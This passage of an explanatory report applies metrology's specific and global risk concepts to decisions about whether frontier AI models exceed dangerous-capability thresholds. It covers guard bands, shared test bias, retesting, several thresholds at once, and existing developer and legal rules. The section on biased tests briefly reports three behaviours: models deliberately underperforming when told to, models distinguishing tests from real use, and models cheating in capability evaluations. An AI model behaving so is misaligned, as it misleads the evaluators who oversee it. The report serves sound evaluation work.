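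The worst case is a population packed just above the threshold. Nearly every model is then dangerous, and the global risk equals the chance that a model at the threshold passes, which is 18% with the acceptance limit at 95.4. Dobbert's assumption excludes this case because it centres the population between two limits, where a tightly packed population is safe. If the mean is unknown as well as the spread, keeping the global risk to 2% for every possible population requires a 2% miss rate at the threshold, and so an acceptance limit of 89.7. Dobbert's approach therefore leads back to a cap on that miss rate when the mean is also unknown.

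## Shared errors, repeated tests and several thresholds

A cap on the miss rate requires no prior, but like every limit described so far, it relies on test errors scattering evenly around the true value. OIML's edition of JCGM 106 assumes that testers have corrected for systematic errors, but they can correct only for the errors they have recognised. In AI testing, several easily missed effects lower scores.

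### Why capability tests often read low

One reason is that testers stop the model too soon. Most tests of AI agents cap how many tokens (the units of text that a model reads and writes) an agent can use on a task. In *How Inference Compute Shapes Frontier LLM Evaluation*, McFadyen, Jorgensen and colleagues (2026) ran six models on five benchmarks with caps ten to a thousand times as high as usual, and added data from two cybersecurity tests. On several benchmarks, including one of research-level mathematics, scores kept rising well past the usual cap.

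AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the cap from 1 million to 10 million tokens improved performance on software tasks by about 25%. On AISI's cybersecurity tasks, raising it from 2.5 million to 50 million increased the best models' estimated time horizon from about 2 hours to 14. Those estimates use an 80% success rate instead of the usual 50%. On a medical benchmark, extra tokens made no difference. AISI thinks they help most where an agent can check its own work, for example by running code.

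The effect can be large enough to reverse a decision. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, suggests that a model with a 5% success rate at 2 million tokens might reach 30% at 50 million. With a threshold of 10%, the result would suggest a pass at the lower cap and a fail at the higher one. An attempt at the higher cap costs only about $10 on average, but a reliable estimate takes many tasks and several attempts at each.

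Weak prompting and tools also lower scores. According to AISI, better techniques for drawing out a model's abilities can improve performance as much as training it with 5 to 20 times the compute.

A model might also underperform deliberately. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2026) describes an experiment that prompted models to aim for particular scores and compared the results with their normal performance. Models that were better at reasoning and following instructions were more prone to underperform. The experiment shows that models can lower their scores when told to, which is weaker evidence than if they had done so unprompted. But AAP's *2026 International AI Safety Report Charts Rapid Changes and Emerging Risks* (2026) reports that some models can tell a test from real use and change their behaviour accordingly.

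Errors can also push scores up. Cheating, for example, occurred in METR's test of GPT-5.6 Sol, and AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* reports it in all of the institute's capability evaluations. The net bias of a test is therefore hard to know without examining the individual attempts.

Whether a token cap causes an error depends on how the developer defined the threshold. A test with a small budget underestimates the model's capability if the threshold concerns what a well-funded attacker could do, but it may be about right if the threshold concerns what someone could do for a few dollars. McFadyen and colleagues recommend reporting performance across a range of budgets, which would let readers apply either definition. If the score is still rising when the budget runs out, it is only a lower bound.

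### What a bias does to each risk

The measurement model needs one more term:

*Y*ₘ = *Y* + *b* + *e*

Here *e* is the random error, which differs from test to test, and *b* is the bias, which is negative if the test reads low. Until now *b* has been zero.

Suppose scores in the running example are 5 points too low and nobody notices. A reported 93.3 then corresponds to an unbiased score of 98.3. The posterior mean is 18 + 0.8 × 98.3 = 96.6 instead of 92.6, which is 0.75 standard deviations below the threshold. The specific consumer's risk is 23%, although the evaluators think it is 5%.

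The other risks also rise. The table uses an acceptance limit of 93.3 throughout.

| | No bias | Scores 5 points low |
|---|---|---|
| Specific risk at a score of 93.3 | 5% | 23% |
| Global consumer's risk | 0.4% | 2.3% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 0.7% | 2.9% |
| Miss rate | 2.6% | 14% |
| Chance that a model at the threshold passes | 9% | 37% |

Setting the acceptance limit without a prior doesn't protect against a shared error. The limit of 91.8 is meant to pass only 5% of models at the threshold, but if scores run 5 points low, 26% of them pass.

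These figures assume that the bias doesn't affect the prior. If the evaluators based their prior on earlier scores from the same test, those scores were probably also too low. If the true population mean is 95 instead of 90, the specific risk at a reported score of 93.3 is 30%.

Evaluators who know the bias can add it back to the score, which is equivalent to lowering the acceptance limit by 5 points to 88.3. Usually they know it only roughly. If they expect scores to run 5 points low, give or take 3, they should add back the 5 points and combine the remaining uncertainty with that of the test: √(5² + 3²) ≈ 5.8. A 5% cap on specific risk then gives an acceptance limit of 87.3. Of the 6-point reduction, 5 points come from the expected bias and 1 from the uncertainty about it.

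The Frontier Model Forum lists a similar allowance among good practices. Developers can leave "buffer room" for better prompting and tools, or treat a result as valid only for a limited time, because outsiders often find new ways to use a model within months of its release. So *b* depends on the date, and a pass that was right at release can become wrong even if the model hasn't changed.

Comparing a new model with an older one already judged safe cancels only the bias common to both. A test with a low token cap underrates the newer model by more, because newer models gain more from extra tokens. For models released over the past year, AISI found that the trend in cybersecurity time horizons was about 60% steeper with the 50-million-token cap than with the 2.5-million one. A comparison made under a low cap will therefore understate how much more capable the newer model is.

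### Errors common to many tests

Evaluators can reduce random error by repeating a test and averaging the scores, but this leaves the bias unchanged. Carobbi and Pennecchi (2015), in *Bayesian analysis of repeated measurements affected by a systematic error*, derive the uncertainty that remains. For *n* readings with standard deviation *s*, all affected by the same unknown error with standard uncertainty *u*ₑ, the posterior variance of the quantity's mean is

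[(*n* − 1)/(*n* − 3)] × *s*²/*n* + *u*ₑ²

The factor in square brackets corrects for estimating the scatter from only *n* readings, and it approaches 1 as *n* grows. More readings shrink the first term but do not change the second.

In the running example, the uncertainty of 5 points could consist of a shared error with a standard deviation of 3 and a random error with a standard deviation of 4, since 3² + 4² = 5². Averaging four runs would reduce the total to 3.6 points and averaging a hundred to just over 3, but no number of runs would reduce it below 3, because averaging does not reduce the shared error.

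A developer reuses its tasks, software and graders, so the same error may affect every model it tests. Setting the acceptance limit too high has the same effect as scoring every model too low. For example, Anthropic's limit of 0.6 on its research suite would be too high for every model if the real threshold corresponded to a score of 0.55.

With a shared error, the expected number of false passes doesn't change, but they tend to occur together. For the running example, with an acceptance limit of 93.3, the expected number is 41 in 10,000 models whether the 5 points of uncertainty are all random or partly shared. The actual number depends on what the shared error happens to be:

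| Shared error | False passes per 10,000 models |
|---|---|
| Scores 3 points high | 2 |
| None | 16 |
| Scores 3 points low | 76 |
| Scores 6 points low | 239 |

The average of 41 comes from weighting every possible shared error by its probability. A real testing programme has only one shared error, and testing more models makes its false-pass rate settle at the rate for that error. If *p*(*b*) is the global consumer's risk given a shared error *b*, the variance of the observed share of false passes among *N* models is

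E[*p*(*b*)(1 − *p*(*b*))]/*N* + Var[*p*(*b*)]

where E is the average over possible values of *b*. The second term doesn't depend on *N*. In this example, it keeps the standard deviation at about 0.65 percentage points or more, which is larger than the expected rate of 0.41%. If the errors were all independent, the standard deviation over 10,000 models would be only 0.06 points.

JCGM 106 states that calculated risks agree with observed frequencies on average. When tests share an error, that average is over many possible testing programmes, so the frequency observed in a single programme can stay far from the calculated risk however many tests it includes.

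A discovered false pass is therefore also evidence about the test. In the example, finding one raises the probability that the next model drawn will also be a false pass from 0.41% to about 1.5%. Evaluators would then have reason to recheck the models they had already passed.

Carobbi and Pennecchi's *Bayesian conformity assessment in presence of systematic measurement errors* (2016) applies the same model to mass-produced electrical goods. Under the industry's "80%/80% rule", the tester must be at least 80% sure that at least 80% of the products are below an interference limit. The tester measures a sample and passes the product if the average plus *k* sample standard deviations is below the limit.

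When shared error is negligible, increasing the sample from 6 to 100 lowers *k* from 1.42 to 0.95, so the manufacturer can use a much narrower margin. When the shared error's uncertainty is as large as the sample standard deviation, the same increase lowers *k* only from 1.97 to 1.69.

Carobbi and Pennecchi compare their method with an older, non-Bayesian one, which generally requires wider margins than theirs when the shared error is large and the sample is small. In their most extreme case, the older method gives a *k* of 15.6 and theirs gives 11.8. They consider their method superior because it makes better use of what the tester knows about the shared error, but this advantage depends on that knowledge being correct. They assume the error has an average of zero and a known uncertainty, as it might after careful calibration. In AI testing, the average is probably not zero and nobody has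 measured the uncertainty.

Under their model, the formula for a prior in Annex B of JCGM 106 counts independent errors twice but treats a shared error correctly. A shared error moves all the scores together, so it adds nothing to their scatter and has to be included separately.

### Testing the same model again

JCGM 106 mentions measuring again as a possible response to a result but doesn't discuss it further. Repeating a test is useful if the evaluators take all the scores into account, but dangerous if the developer needs only one pass.

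A model exactly at the threshold has a 9% chance of scoring 93.3 or less. Its chance of doing so at least once in five independent tests is 1 − 0.91⁵, or about 38%. If every developer tested each model five times and kept the lowest score, the number of false passes among 10,000 models would rise from 41 to 184.

Suppose a developer tests a model five times and gets scores of 101, 98, 105, 103 and 93. The specific risk depends on what the assessor knows:

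| What the assessor knows | Specific risk |
|---|---|
| One score of 93, apparently from the only test | 4.5% |
| A score of 93, the lowest of five | 24% |
| All five scores | 41% |

An assessor who sees all five scores multiplies their likelihoods together. With normal errors, this is equivalent to a single test with an uncertainty of 5/√5 ≈ 2.2 points and a score of 100, the average of the low score and the four higher ones.

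A developer's plan to stop at the first pass gives this assessor no further information about the model, because the decision to keep testing depended only on scores the assessor has already taken into account. The stopping rule still affects the miss rate, as it did when evaluators extended the 29-trial test.

The assessor who sees only the 93 is misled because the choice of which score to report depended on the scores. A model with a capability of 105 rarely scores 93, but with enough attempts it will. If a developer can retest without limit and report only the pass, every model passes eventually, so a pass is no evidence about the model. An assessor who knows the number of attempts can partly correct for this by multiplying the likelihood of the 93 by the probability that the other four scores were higher, which is greater for a more capable model.

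Selective reporting can be hard to spot. A developer might try several task suites, prompts or versions of the grading software, each for a good reason, and publish the results that seem most sensible. If low scores seem more sensible to someone who wants to release the model, the effect is similar to hiding failed tests.

Full reporting can benefit the developer too. With five independent tests, a 5% cap on specific risk allows an average score of up to 96.7. A model with a true capability of 90 would then pass 99.9% of the time, compared with 75% for a single test, where the limit is 93.3. If 3 of the 5 points of uncertainty came from a shared error, the limit on the average would drop to 95.1, because averaging wouldn't reduce the shared error.

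#### Two-stage procedures

An evaluator can also save the second test for unclear cases. *Statistical methods* (ISO 10576, 2022) recommends a two-stage procedure for checking conformity. Compared with a single test, it gives items just inside the limit a better chance of passing, but it also slightly raises the chance for items just outside it. Where that is unacceptable, the standard provides a one-stage procedure.

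To see the size of this trade-off in the running example, suppose a model passes at once if it scores 91.8 or less and fails at once if it scores 108.2 or more. Otherwise the evaluators test it again, and it passes if the two scores average 94.2 or less. Each pass limit, used alone, would let through 5% of models at the threshold. Together they let through 8%, because such a model has two chances to pass. A model with a true capability of 90 passes 90% of the time, up from 64% with the first test alone. Testing every model twice and using only the average would pass that model 88% of the time and a model at the threshold 5% of the time, but it would require more tests.

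ISO also calls for a check that the results of the two stages are consistent. In AI testing, a large difference may mean that the second test used better prompts or tools, in which case the results shouldn't be averaged. If a model scores 93 with poor tools and 105 with good ones, and the threshold concerns what the model can do with good tools, the average would understate its capability.

### Several thresholds at once

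Developers usually test a model for several dangerous capabilities, but JCGM 106 covers only one property at a time. Although each pass may be unlikely to be false, the chance that at least one is false can be high.

Chemists face the same problem with materials that have several regulated ingredients. Kuselman, Pennecchi and colleagues (2020), in the *IUPAC/CITAC Guide*, published by the International Union of Pure and Applied Chemistry, define the total specific consumer's risk as the probability that an accepted item fails to conform as a whole. With two properties whose specific risks are *R*₁ and *R*₂, and independent errors and true values, it is

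*R*₁ + *R*₂ − *R*₁*R*₂

The last term avoids double-counting cases where both properties are over their limits. If a model scores 93.3 on each of two separate capability tests like the one in the running example, each specific risk is 5% and the total is 9.75%. To keep the total at 5%, the evaluators would have to lower both acceptance limits to about 91.6. With four capabilities at 5% each, the total is 19%.

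In one of the guide's examples, industrial alcohol is exempt from drinks tax if it contains enough of three additives that make it undrinkable. A batch meets all three minimum levels when measured, but the risks that the true levels are too low are 1.4%, 4.5% and 13.8%. The risk that at least one is too low is 19%, so a customs officer who looked at each additive separately would underestimate the chance of wrongly exempting the batch.

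The total global consumer's risk is the probability that an item drawn from the population passes every test and is over at least one limit. For independent properties, the guide's long formula is equivalent to

P(pass₁) × P(pass₂) × … − [P(pass₁) − *R*₁] × [P(pass₂) − *R*₂] × …

where each *R* is now a global risk. The first product is the chance of passing every test, and the second is the chance that every pass is right. Kuselman and colleagues calculate the total for two, three and four properties, each with a 90% chance of passing and a global risk of 5%, and conclude that it rises with the number of properties. Continuing their calculation shows that this isn't always true:

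| Number of properties | Total global risk | Share of overall passes that are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5% | 6% |
| 2 | 9% | 11% |
| 4 | 13% | 20% |
| 8 | 16% | 37% |
| 20 | 8% | 68% |

With 20 properties, only 12% of items pass every test, so there are few false passes. But most items that pass are over at least one limit. The global risk falls while a pass becomes less trustworthy, as happens when a population has moved far past a single threshold.

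Capabilities are unlikely to be independent, since a model that is good at one kind of technical work is often good at others. Kuselman and colleagues handle this by replacing the prior and the likelihood with joint distributions over all the properties, and warn that the effect of correlation is hard to predict. Suppose the running example's prior applies to both biology and cybersecurity, the true capabilities have a correlation of 0.8, and the test errors are independent. If a model scores 93.3 on both, each risk falls slightly, to 4%, and the total risk is about 7.5%. If it scores 93.3 on biology and 80 on cybersecurity, the risk for biology alone is only 0.7%, because the low cybersecurity score is evidence that the model is less capable overall.

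That reassurance disappears if the same problem, such as a token cap or weak tools, lowered both scores. If both tests score 5 points too low without the evaluators noticing, and the capabilities are otherwise independent, two scores of 93.3 carry a risk of 23% each. The total risk is then 40%, about four times what the evaluators would calculate.

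## Which risk existing rules limit, in calibration and in frontier AI

Dobbert designed his guard band to meet a limit in ANSI/NCSL Z540.3, a 2006 US standard for calibrating measuring equipment. When a laboratory checks whether an instrument is within tolerance, the standard requires that the probability of incorrect acceptance decisions "shall not exceed 2% and shall be documented". The requirement doesn't specify whether the 2% applies to each accepted instrument or to an average over many, and specialists have interpreted it both ways.

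### Six ways to meet a 2% limit

Laboratories used to follow a rule of thumb that their equipment should be at least four times as accurate as the instrument under test. *A Study of and Recommendations for Applying the False Acceptance Risk Specification* (Deaver and Somppi) describes how the 2006 standard replaced such ratios with a stated limit on the risk of false acceptance. However, a test uncertainty ratio of at least 4 still counts as meeting the limit, and the limit doesn't apply if the client agrees to receive the measurements without a claim of compliance.

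A handbook to the standard, published in 2009, offers six methods of compliance, which limit different probabilities:

- Methods 1 and 2 limit the joint risk, using data on how similar instruments vary. Method 1 needs these data for every point on the scale that the laboratory tests. Method 2 estimates them from how often whole instruments are within tolerance.
- Method 3 limits the conditional false accept risk, which is the share of accepted items that are bad.
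- Method 4 limits the specific risk, calculated from a prior and the reading.
- Method 5 also limits the specific risk but ignores the prior, so the guard band depends only on the measurement uncertainty.
- Method 6 sets the guard band from the test uncertainty ratio alone, as Dobbert's does, and aims to keep the joint risk within 2% whatever the spread of the population.

Quality Magazine likewise describes Method 5 as a rule for specific risk and Method 6 as a rule for global risk.

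The choice of method can matter more than the choice of percentage. This is what a 2% limit would mean in the running example:

| What the 2% limits | Methods | Acceptance limit | Specific risk at the limit | Conforming models that fail, as a share of all models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Joint risk | 1, 2 | 97.9 | 20% | 10% |
| Share of passes that are wrong | 3 | 96.8 | 15% | 13% |
| Risk of each pass | 4 | 91.0 | 2% | 31% |
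| Risk of each pass, prior ignored | 5 | 89.7 | 1.1% | 35% |

Method 6 is missing because its formulas assume a tolerance limit on both sides. Deaver and Somppi describe Method 4's guard bands as the widest of the six, but here Method 5 gives a wider one because the prior favours the model. With a prior mean of 110, the limit under Method 4 would drop to 86.0, making its guard band wider than Method 5's.

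Deaver and Somppi consider all six methods valid but recommend Method 6 for most working laboratories, because it takes little calculation and rejects the fewest good instruments. They object that Method 5 bases the guard band on the worst individual measurement the laboratory would accept, which gives too little weight to false rejections. Their preferred version of Method 6 sets the acceptance limits at ±√(*T*² − *U*²), where *U* is the half-width of the 95% interval. For an instrument with limits of ±10 and *U* = 5, this accepts readings within ±8.7, almost the same as Dobbert's ±8.6.

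Both authors worked for Fluke, which makes calibration equipment, and their conclusion reaffirms the company's existing practice. But the cost they want to avoid is real. When a laboratory fails an instrument, the instrument's owner has to investigate every product that relied on it, and ILAC's *Guidelines on Decision Rules and Statements of Conformity* (2019) notes that this can lead to expensive recalls.

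### Control in advance or at the bench

NASA's handbook on measurement risk distinguishes two ways to control risk. In process-level, or program-level, control, the laboratory sets its acceptance limits before testing, based on the share of instruments it expects to be within tolerance and the uncertainty it expects in its measurements. In bench-level control, the technician calculates the risk from each reading as it comes in and bases the decision directly on that risk, so guard bands are unnecessary.

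When there is prior information, NASA recommends either process-level control or Bayesian analysis at the bench. It prefers the Bayesian analysis, which gives a more explicit measure of the risk of a false acceptance and lets the technician decide on the spot whether to adjust a particular instrument. If the distributions are normal, an ordinary spreadsheet can do the calculation.

NASA uses a prior mainly because the probability of being within tolerance before the test often affects the risk more than any other variable. The handbook therefore calls methods that omit this probability deficient. It accepts them only if "absolutely nothing" is known beforehand, in which case it recommends calculating the risk from the measurement uncertainty alone.

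It ranks the 4:1 ratio last. The ratio dates from a time when laboratories couldn't easily compute risks, and it limits the risk to an unknown level. If every instrument of a given type is within tolerance, the risk is zero whatever the ratio. The ratio also requires two tolerance limits, so it couldn't apply to a capability threshold, which is a single limit.

This recommendation suits calibration programmes, which routinely record how often each type of instrument is out of tolerance, but evaluators of frontier models have no such records. In the earlier example of a developer's five scores, two reasonable priors put the next model's chance of being over the threshold at 9% and 65%. An evaluator who followed NASA's advice could therefore get very different answers depending on the prior they chose.

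ILAC lets a laboratory report specific or global risk depending on the information available. Some specialists hold that a laboratory can report only specific risk if it measures one instrument and knows nothing about that instrument's history or how others of its type behave. The laboratory can report global risk when the customer tracks results by model number and adjusts the time between calibrations so that a target share of instruments pass.

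The customer in ILAC's example keeps the population away from the limits. AI developers do roughly the opposite, because they try to make each generation more capable, and dangerous capabilities often improve along with useful ones.

#### Reporting both risks

A laboratory can base its pass/fail decision on one type of risk and report the other. In *A Pragmatic Method for Pass/Fail Conformance Reporting* (2010), Dobbert and Stern describe how the electronics company Agilent did this when it needed a single report format for customers whose national rules differed. They consider controlling the risk for a population and controlling it for an individual device equally viable under the US standard.

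In their format, the acceptance limit determines whether an instrument passes, and the report marks any pass whose 95% interval extends beyond the tolerance. In one example, a device's power may differ from its setting by at most 1.00 decibel. The acceptance limit is 0.91 decibels, and the 95% interval extends 0.40 either side of the measured difference. A difference of 0.60 is a plain pass, 0.80 is a marked pass and 1.00 is a marked fail.

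If the laboratory ignores the prior, the specific risk is 2.3% for a reading of 0.60, 16% for a reading of 0.80, and 33% for a reading exactly at the acceptance limit. The mark is a warning to the customer about the second and third readings, but it does not change the decision.

Sources use the same terms for different risks. Dobbert and Stern use "conditional false accept risk" for the risk given a particular reading, while NASA uses it for the share of accepted items that are non-conforming. ILAC defines global risk as the average probability that an accepted item is non-conforming, which is the same share, but then refers readers to the JCGM 106 formulas for the joint risk. Anyone who compares two published figures has to check which formulas produced them.

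### Rules for the single item

Other guidance starts from the individual item. For example, the Bureau of Indian Standards points out that the default 95% conformance probability in ISO 14253-1 keeps the risk constant however large the uncertainty is compared with the tolerance.

ILAC lists several such rules, with the guard band as a multiple of *U*. All the risks assume normal errors and a single limit, and they ignore the prior:

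| Guard band | Highest specific risk of a false pass |
|---|---|
| None | 50% |
| 0.83*U* (ISO 14253-1) | 5% |
| *U* | 2.5% |
| 1.5*U* | 0.16% |
| 3*U* | Less than one in a million |

ILAC's list also includes a rule for "uncritical" cases that moves the acceptance limit the other way, to *U* beyond the tolerance limit. A rejected item then has at most a 2.5% chance of conforming, but an item that only just passes has about a 97.5% chance of being over the tolerance limit.

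That direction makes sense when a false fail is the worse error. The World Anti-Doping Agency adds a guard band above the permitted level, so a laboratory reports an athlete only when it is confident that the true level was too high. ILAC also cites speeding tickets, for which an example in JCGM 106 requires 99.9% certainty that the driver broke the limit. A safety rule that likewise failed an AI model only on proof of danger would pass many models that were probably over the threshold.

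The anti-doping rule also addresses uneven tests. Its guard band is 1.645 times the largest uncertainty the agency permits, whatever uncertainty a laboratory achieves, so every athlete faces the same limit.

UKAS treats the probability of false acceptance as the specific risk. It notes in its guide that if the uncertainty is different each time, as in most calibrations, the laboratory can't fix an acceptance limit in advance and has to calculate the risk case by case.

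UKAS also covers tests that rely on an examiner's judgement. In one example, a laboratory may report how a sample smells only if the examiner showed at least 99.5% reliability in that day's proficiency test. Evaluators could set a similar requirement for the people or AI models that grade attempts at dangerous tasks.

Eurachem's *Use of uncertainty information in compliance assessment* (2021), a guide for analytical chemists, covers both risks. The second edition added an annex introducing them, along with rules that allow an inconclusive result.

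Whichever risk a laboratory chooses to limit, ISO/IEC 17025, the international standard for testing laboratories, requires it to agree the decision rule with the customer and to document it, taking into account the risk of false acceptance and false rejection. ILAC expects the documents to specify whether that risk is specific or global. It also expects the parties to agree the rule before any measurements, because a result that passes with one guard band may fail with another.

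According to UKAS, published test standards often contain no decision rule and don't mention uncertainty, so the laboratory has to agree the missing parts with its customer.

### What earns a pass in frontier AI

Frontier AI rules have a similar gap. They describe the relevant capabilities in some detail but give little guidance on how uncertain evidence should affect the decision.

The Frontier Model Forum describes three kinds of assessment that developers commonly use, each with its own way to pass:

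- In a relative assessment, a new model passes if it is less capable than an earlier model already judged safe, or about as capable as one whose safeguards it will share.
- In a bottleneck assessment, experts identify a skill that would-be attackers lack, such as laboratory technique, and the model passes if it can't supply that skill.
- In a threat simulation, novices attempt a harmless version of an attack with and without the model, and it passes if it doesn't help them enough to matter.

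The Forum recommends accounting for statistical uncertainty in all three, but doesn't specify an acceptable probability of error. Uncertainty matters even for the relative assessment, which looks the simplest. In the running example, suppose the safe model scored 90 and the new one scores 88. The difference between two scores has an uncertainty of √(5² + 5²) ≈ 7.1 points, so if the evaluators ignore the priors, the new model has a 39% chance of being more capable than the safe one.

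#### The European code

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice (2025) is a voluntary code that helps companies show they comply with the AI Act. Its signatories define tiers of risk in terms of measurable capabilities, or use other criteria if tiers don't suit the risk. They then decide whether each risk is acceptable, and must include a safety margin.

This margin is a guard band. It must allow for capability gains after the assessment, tests that fail to draw out everything the model can do, and people circumventing safeguards. The code also mentions the historical accuracy of similar assessments, which is evidence about how often a testing process goes wrong across many models. But it doesn't set the margin's width or the probability of error it should achieve.

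#### The developers' frameworks

The version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy that applied during most of 2025 required staff to make a convincing case that a model had not reached a capability threshold. If they couldn't, the company would treat the model as though it had. A model therefore failed if too much doubt remained, but the policy didn't specify how much doubt was allowed.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, as revised in April 2025, begins with automated tests that serve as proxies for the dangerous capability. Each test has an indicator score, chosen in advance, which suggests that a model may have crossed the threshold. Reaching that score can lead to further investigation, and an internal safety group weighs the results and advises the company's leadership. The indicator score therefore works more like the first limit in a two-stage test than a final acceptance limit.

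The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses an "alert threshold" that a model should reach before a critical capability level. The gap allows for progress between one round of tests and the next. Google reported in 2025 that Gemini 2.5 Pro had passed the alert threshold for cyberattacks but not the critical level. The framework doesn't specify how much of the gap, if any, is for measurement error.

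#### The state laws

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish how they define and assess thresholds for catastrophic risk. The law defines such a risk partly by its scale, as more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, from a single incident. It lets each developer choose its own capability thresholds and decision rule.

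New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, also requires large developers to publish safety frameworks. They must report critical safety incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers (*New York RAISE Act*, 2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster describes a similar Illinois law as the first in any state to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028 (*Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI*, 2026).

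Incident reports could eventually help regulators estimate how often developers wrongly pass a model, though the reports would miss any false pass that caused no incident. Auditors can check whether a developer followed its own rule, but not whether it kept to an error rate it never stated.

| Rule | What earns a pass | How uncertainty affects the decision |
|---|---|---|
| EU code | The risk is acceptable by the company's own criteria | Through a safety margin of unspecified width |
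| Anthropic, 2025 | A convincing case that the model lacks the capability | Unresolved doubt means a fail |
| OpenAI, 2025 | Low scores on stand-in tests, or a judgement after further study | Through the judgement of an internal group |
| Google DeepMind, 2025 | Results below the alert threshold | The alert comes before the critical level |
| State laws | Whatever the developer's framework requires | Left to the developer |

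None of these rules sets a maximum probability of a false pass, either for one model or across many. They all concern the model under assessment, so the closest equivalent in metrology is a limit on specific risk with no numerical value specified.

### Three decisions

In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards to keep it from helping people make chemical, biological or nuclear weapons. The company could no longer rule out that the model was over the relevant threshold, though it had not concluded that it was. In one trial, people who used the model to write plans for acquiring biological weapons scored about 2.5 times as high as people who had only the internet. That July, OpenAI similarly applied its High-level biological safeguards to ChatGPT agent as a precaution, without definitive evidence that the model had reached the High threshold.

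These decisions are like failing a model whose score falls in the guard band, which can be the right decision even if the model later turns out to conform.

Six months later, Anthropic made the opposite decision in another close case, passing Claude Opus 4.5 despite the model's score of 0.604 on the research suite. The two decisions may be consistent, because specific risk depends on all the evidence and the staff survey supported a pass.

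How strong the survey evidence had to be depends on the risk implied by the score and the company's limit on that risk. Suppose the score alone implied a 30% chance that the model was over the threshold, and the company wanted at most 5%. The survey result would have to be about eight times as likely if the model lacked the capability as if it had it. The 18 staff members worked at the same company and used the same tools, so their answers were not 18 independent pieces of evidence. Without a stated limit and some estimate of the survey's reliability, outsiders can't tell whether the survey evidence was strong enough.

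#### A result far from the limit

Some decisions are not close. Suppose a capability threshold is a 50% success rate at breaking into a simulated company network, and a model succeeds in all five attempts.

Random error hardly matters to a result like this. With a uniform prior, the probability that the true success rate is below 50% is 1.6%. For almost any cap, limiting either specific or global risk would lead to the same decision as simple acceptance.

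The remaining doubt is about the test. For example, if the simulated network had no active defenders, the result might overstate what the model could do against a real company, and more runs under the same conditions wouldn't show whether it does. Because the decision is a fail, the possible error is a false fail, and its probability is the specific producer's risk.

Such a result could also show that the prior is outdated. If earlier models had never succeeded on the same network, evaluators who assumed that new models came from the same population would have thought five successes in a row very unlikely.

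### Plans for a method

Nobody appears to have applied the distinction between specific and global risk to a frontier model. Kaur calculates the odds after a clean red-team result, which is close to specific risk, and Bilson and colleagues apply conformity assessment ideas to AI classifiers. Neither compares the two risks for a capability threshold.

European metrologists may develop some of the tools. In 2025 EURAMET, the association of Europe's national measurement institutes, published a call for research proposals titled *Metrological foundations for benchmarking the performance of Artificial Intelligence*. One objective is a general method for assessing "decision risks in conformity assessment and AI classification tasks". The call also covers how decision-makers should use the resulting uncertainties, particularly in critical fields such as medical diagnosis. Projects can last up to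 three years, with an expected average EU contribution of €2.1 million.

According to the call, technical standards for testing AI under the EU's AI Act have progressed slowly because there are no generally accepted metrics. Most of its suggested applications, such as calculating radiotherapy doses or driving a car, involve an AI system whose output people need to trust. In a capability test, the AI model is instead the item that might exceed a limit.

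One method that EURAMET suggests could still be useful for both. Item-response models, which come from educational testing, estimate a test-taker's ability from its results on tasks of varying difficulty. In a common version, the probability that a model of ability θ solves a task of difficulty *b* is

1 / (1 + exp(−*a*(θ − *b*)))

where *a* measures how sharply the task separates weaker models from stronger ones. A model whose ability equals the difficulty succeeds half the time. With a prior for θ, the results give a posterior, and the specific risk is the part of it above the threshold. Adding a distribution of ability across models gives the global risk as well. Evaluators would still have to decide which θ corresponds to a dangerous capability.

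## Which risk to control when deciding about one frontier model

No existing rule for frontier AI sets a maximum probability of a false pass, so a developer or regulator that wanted one would have to choose which probability to limit. It could limit the specific risk of the model under test, an average over many models (the global risk or the conditional false accept risk), or the miss rate. Specific risk is the best choice for a decision about one model, because it is the only one of these that gives the probability that this model is over the threshold given its own result. Its weakness is that it depends on a prior, which may be badly chosen. The other quantities are useful mainly for limiting the damage from a bad prior.

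### The case for specific risk

Under simple acceptance in the running example, 4.2% of the models that pass are over the threshold. A model that scores 80 and a model that scores 99 both pass, but the first has a specific risk of 0.003% and the second has a specific risk of 27%, so 4.2% is the wrong figure for either model once its score is known.

Specific risk also suits decisions in which one mistake could do serious harm. In *From Confusion to Clarity*, Zumbrun, Jester and Cenker (2025) advise calibration laboratories to control specific risk where a single false acceptance could have serious consequences, as with aerospace or medical devices, and global risk for routine, high-volume work.

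A cap on the average, by contrast, lets low-risk models make up for a high-risk one. With resistors, the profit on the good ones could pay for a bad one. But if a false pass leads to many deaths, correct decisions about other models don't undo it. If the developer has published the model's weights (the numbers that define it), nobody can recall the model. The cost cutoff described earlier can account for this by treating a false pass as thousands of times as bad as a false fail, which lowers the permitted risk for every model.

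### Who chooses the prior

The main objection is that specific risk depends on a prior, which an interested party may choose. Suppose a developer argues that its recent models had capabilities close to 80 and persuades the evaluators to use a prior with mean 80 and standard deviation 5. The acceptance limit for a 5% cap on specific risk then rises from 93.3 to 108.4, which is above the threshold. A model with a true capability of 105 would pass 75% of the time, and the evaluators could still report that every pass had a specific risk of at most 5%.

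Economists call this a principal-agent problem. A principal, such as a regulator, controls access to something that a better-informed agent wants. *Principal-agent hypothesis testing under adaptive experimentation* (2026) gives the example of a drug regulator deciding how widely a company may market a treatment. The regulator can't solve the problem by asking the company for its prior because, as *Instance-Adaptive Hypothesis Tests with Heterogeneous Agents* (2025) points out, nothing guarantees a truthful answer. AI developers have a similar advantage over regulators because they run internal tests and watch their models train.

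Bates, Jordan and colleagues (2023), in *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science*, show that a regulator can sometimes learn enough from what the company does. Suppose a trial costs *C*, approval is worth *R*, and an ineffective drug has at most a probability τ of approval. A company that wants to avoid an expected loss runs the trial only if it thinks its chance of approval is at least *C*/*R*. At most τ of that chance can come from the possibility that the drug is ineffective and gets approved anyway. So, by the company's own prior,

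P(ineffective | approved) ≤ τ / (*C*/*R*) = τ*R*/*C*

The regulator obtains this limit without knowing the prior. A second theorem gives the same limit on the share of wrong approvals even if companies have incorrect priors or none, provided that companies as a group expect to at least break even on their trials.

The limit is useful only if the trial costs enough relative to the reward. With a trial cost of $50 million, a reward of $1 billion and τ at 0.5%, at most 10% of approvals are wrong. If the reward is $100 billion, the formula gives a figure above 100%, so it no longer limits the share of approvals that are wrong.

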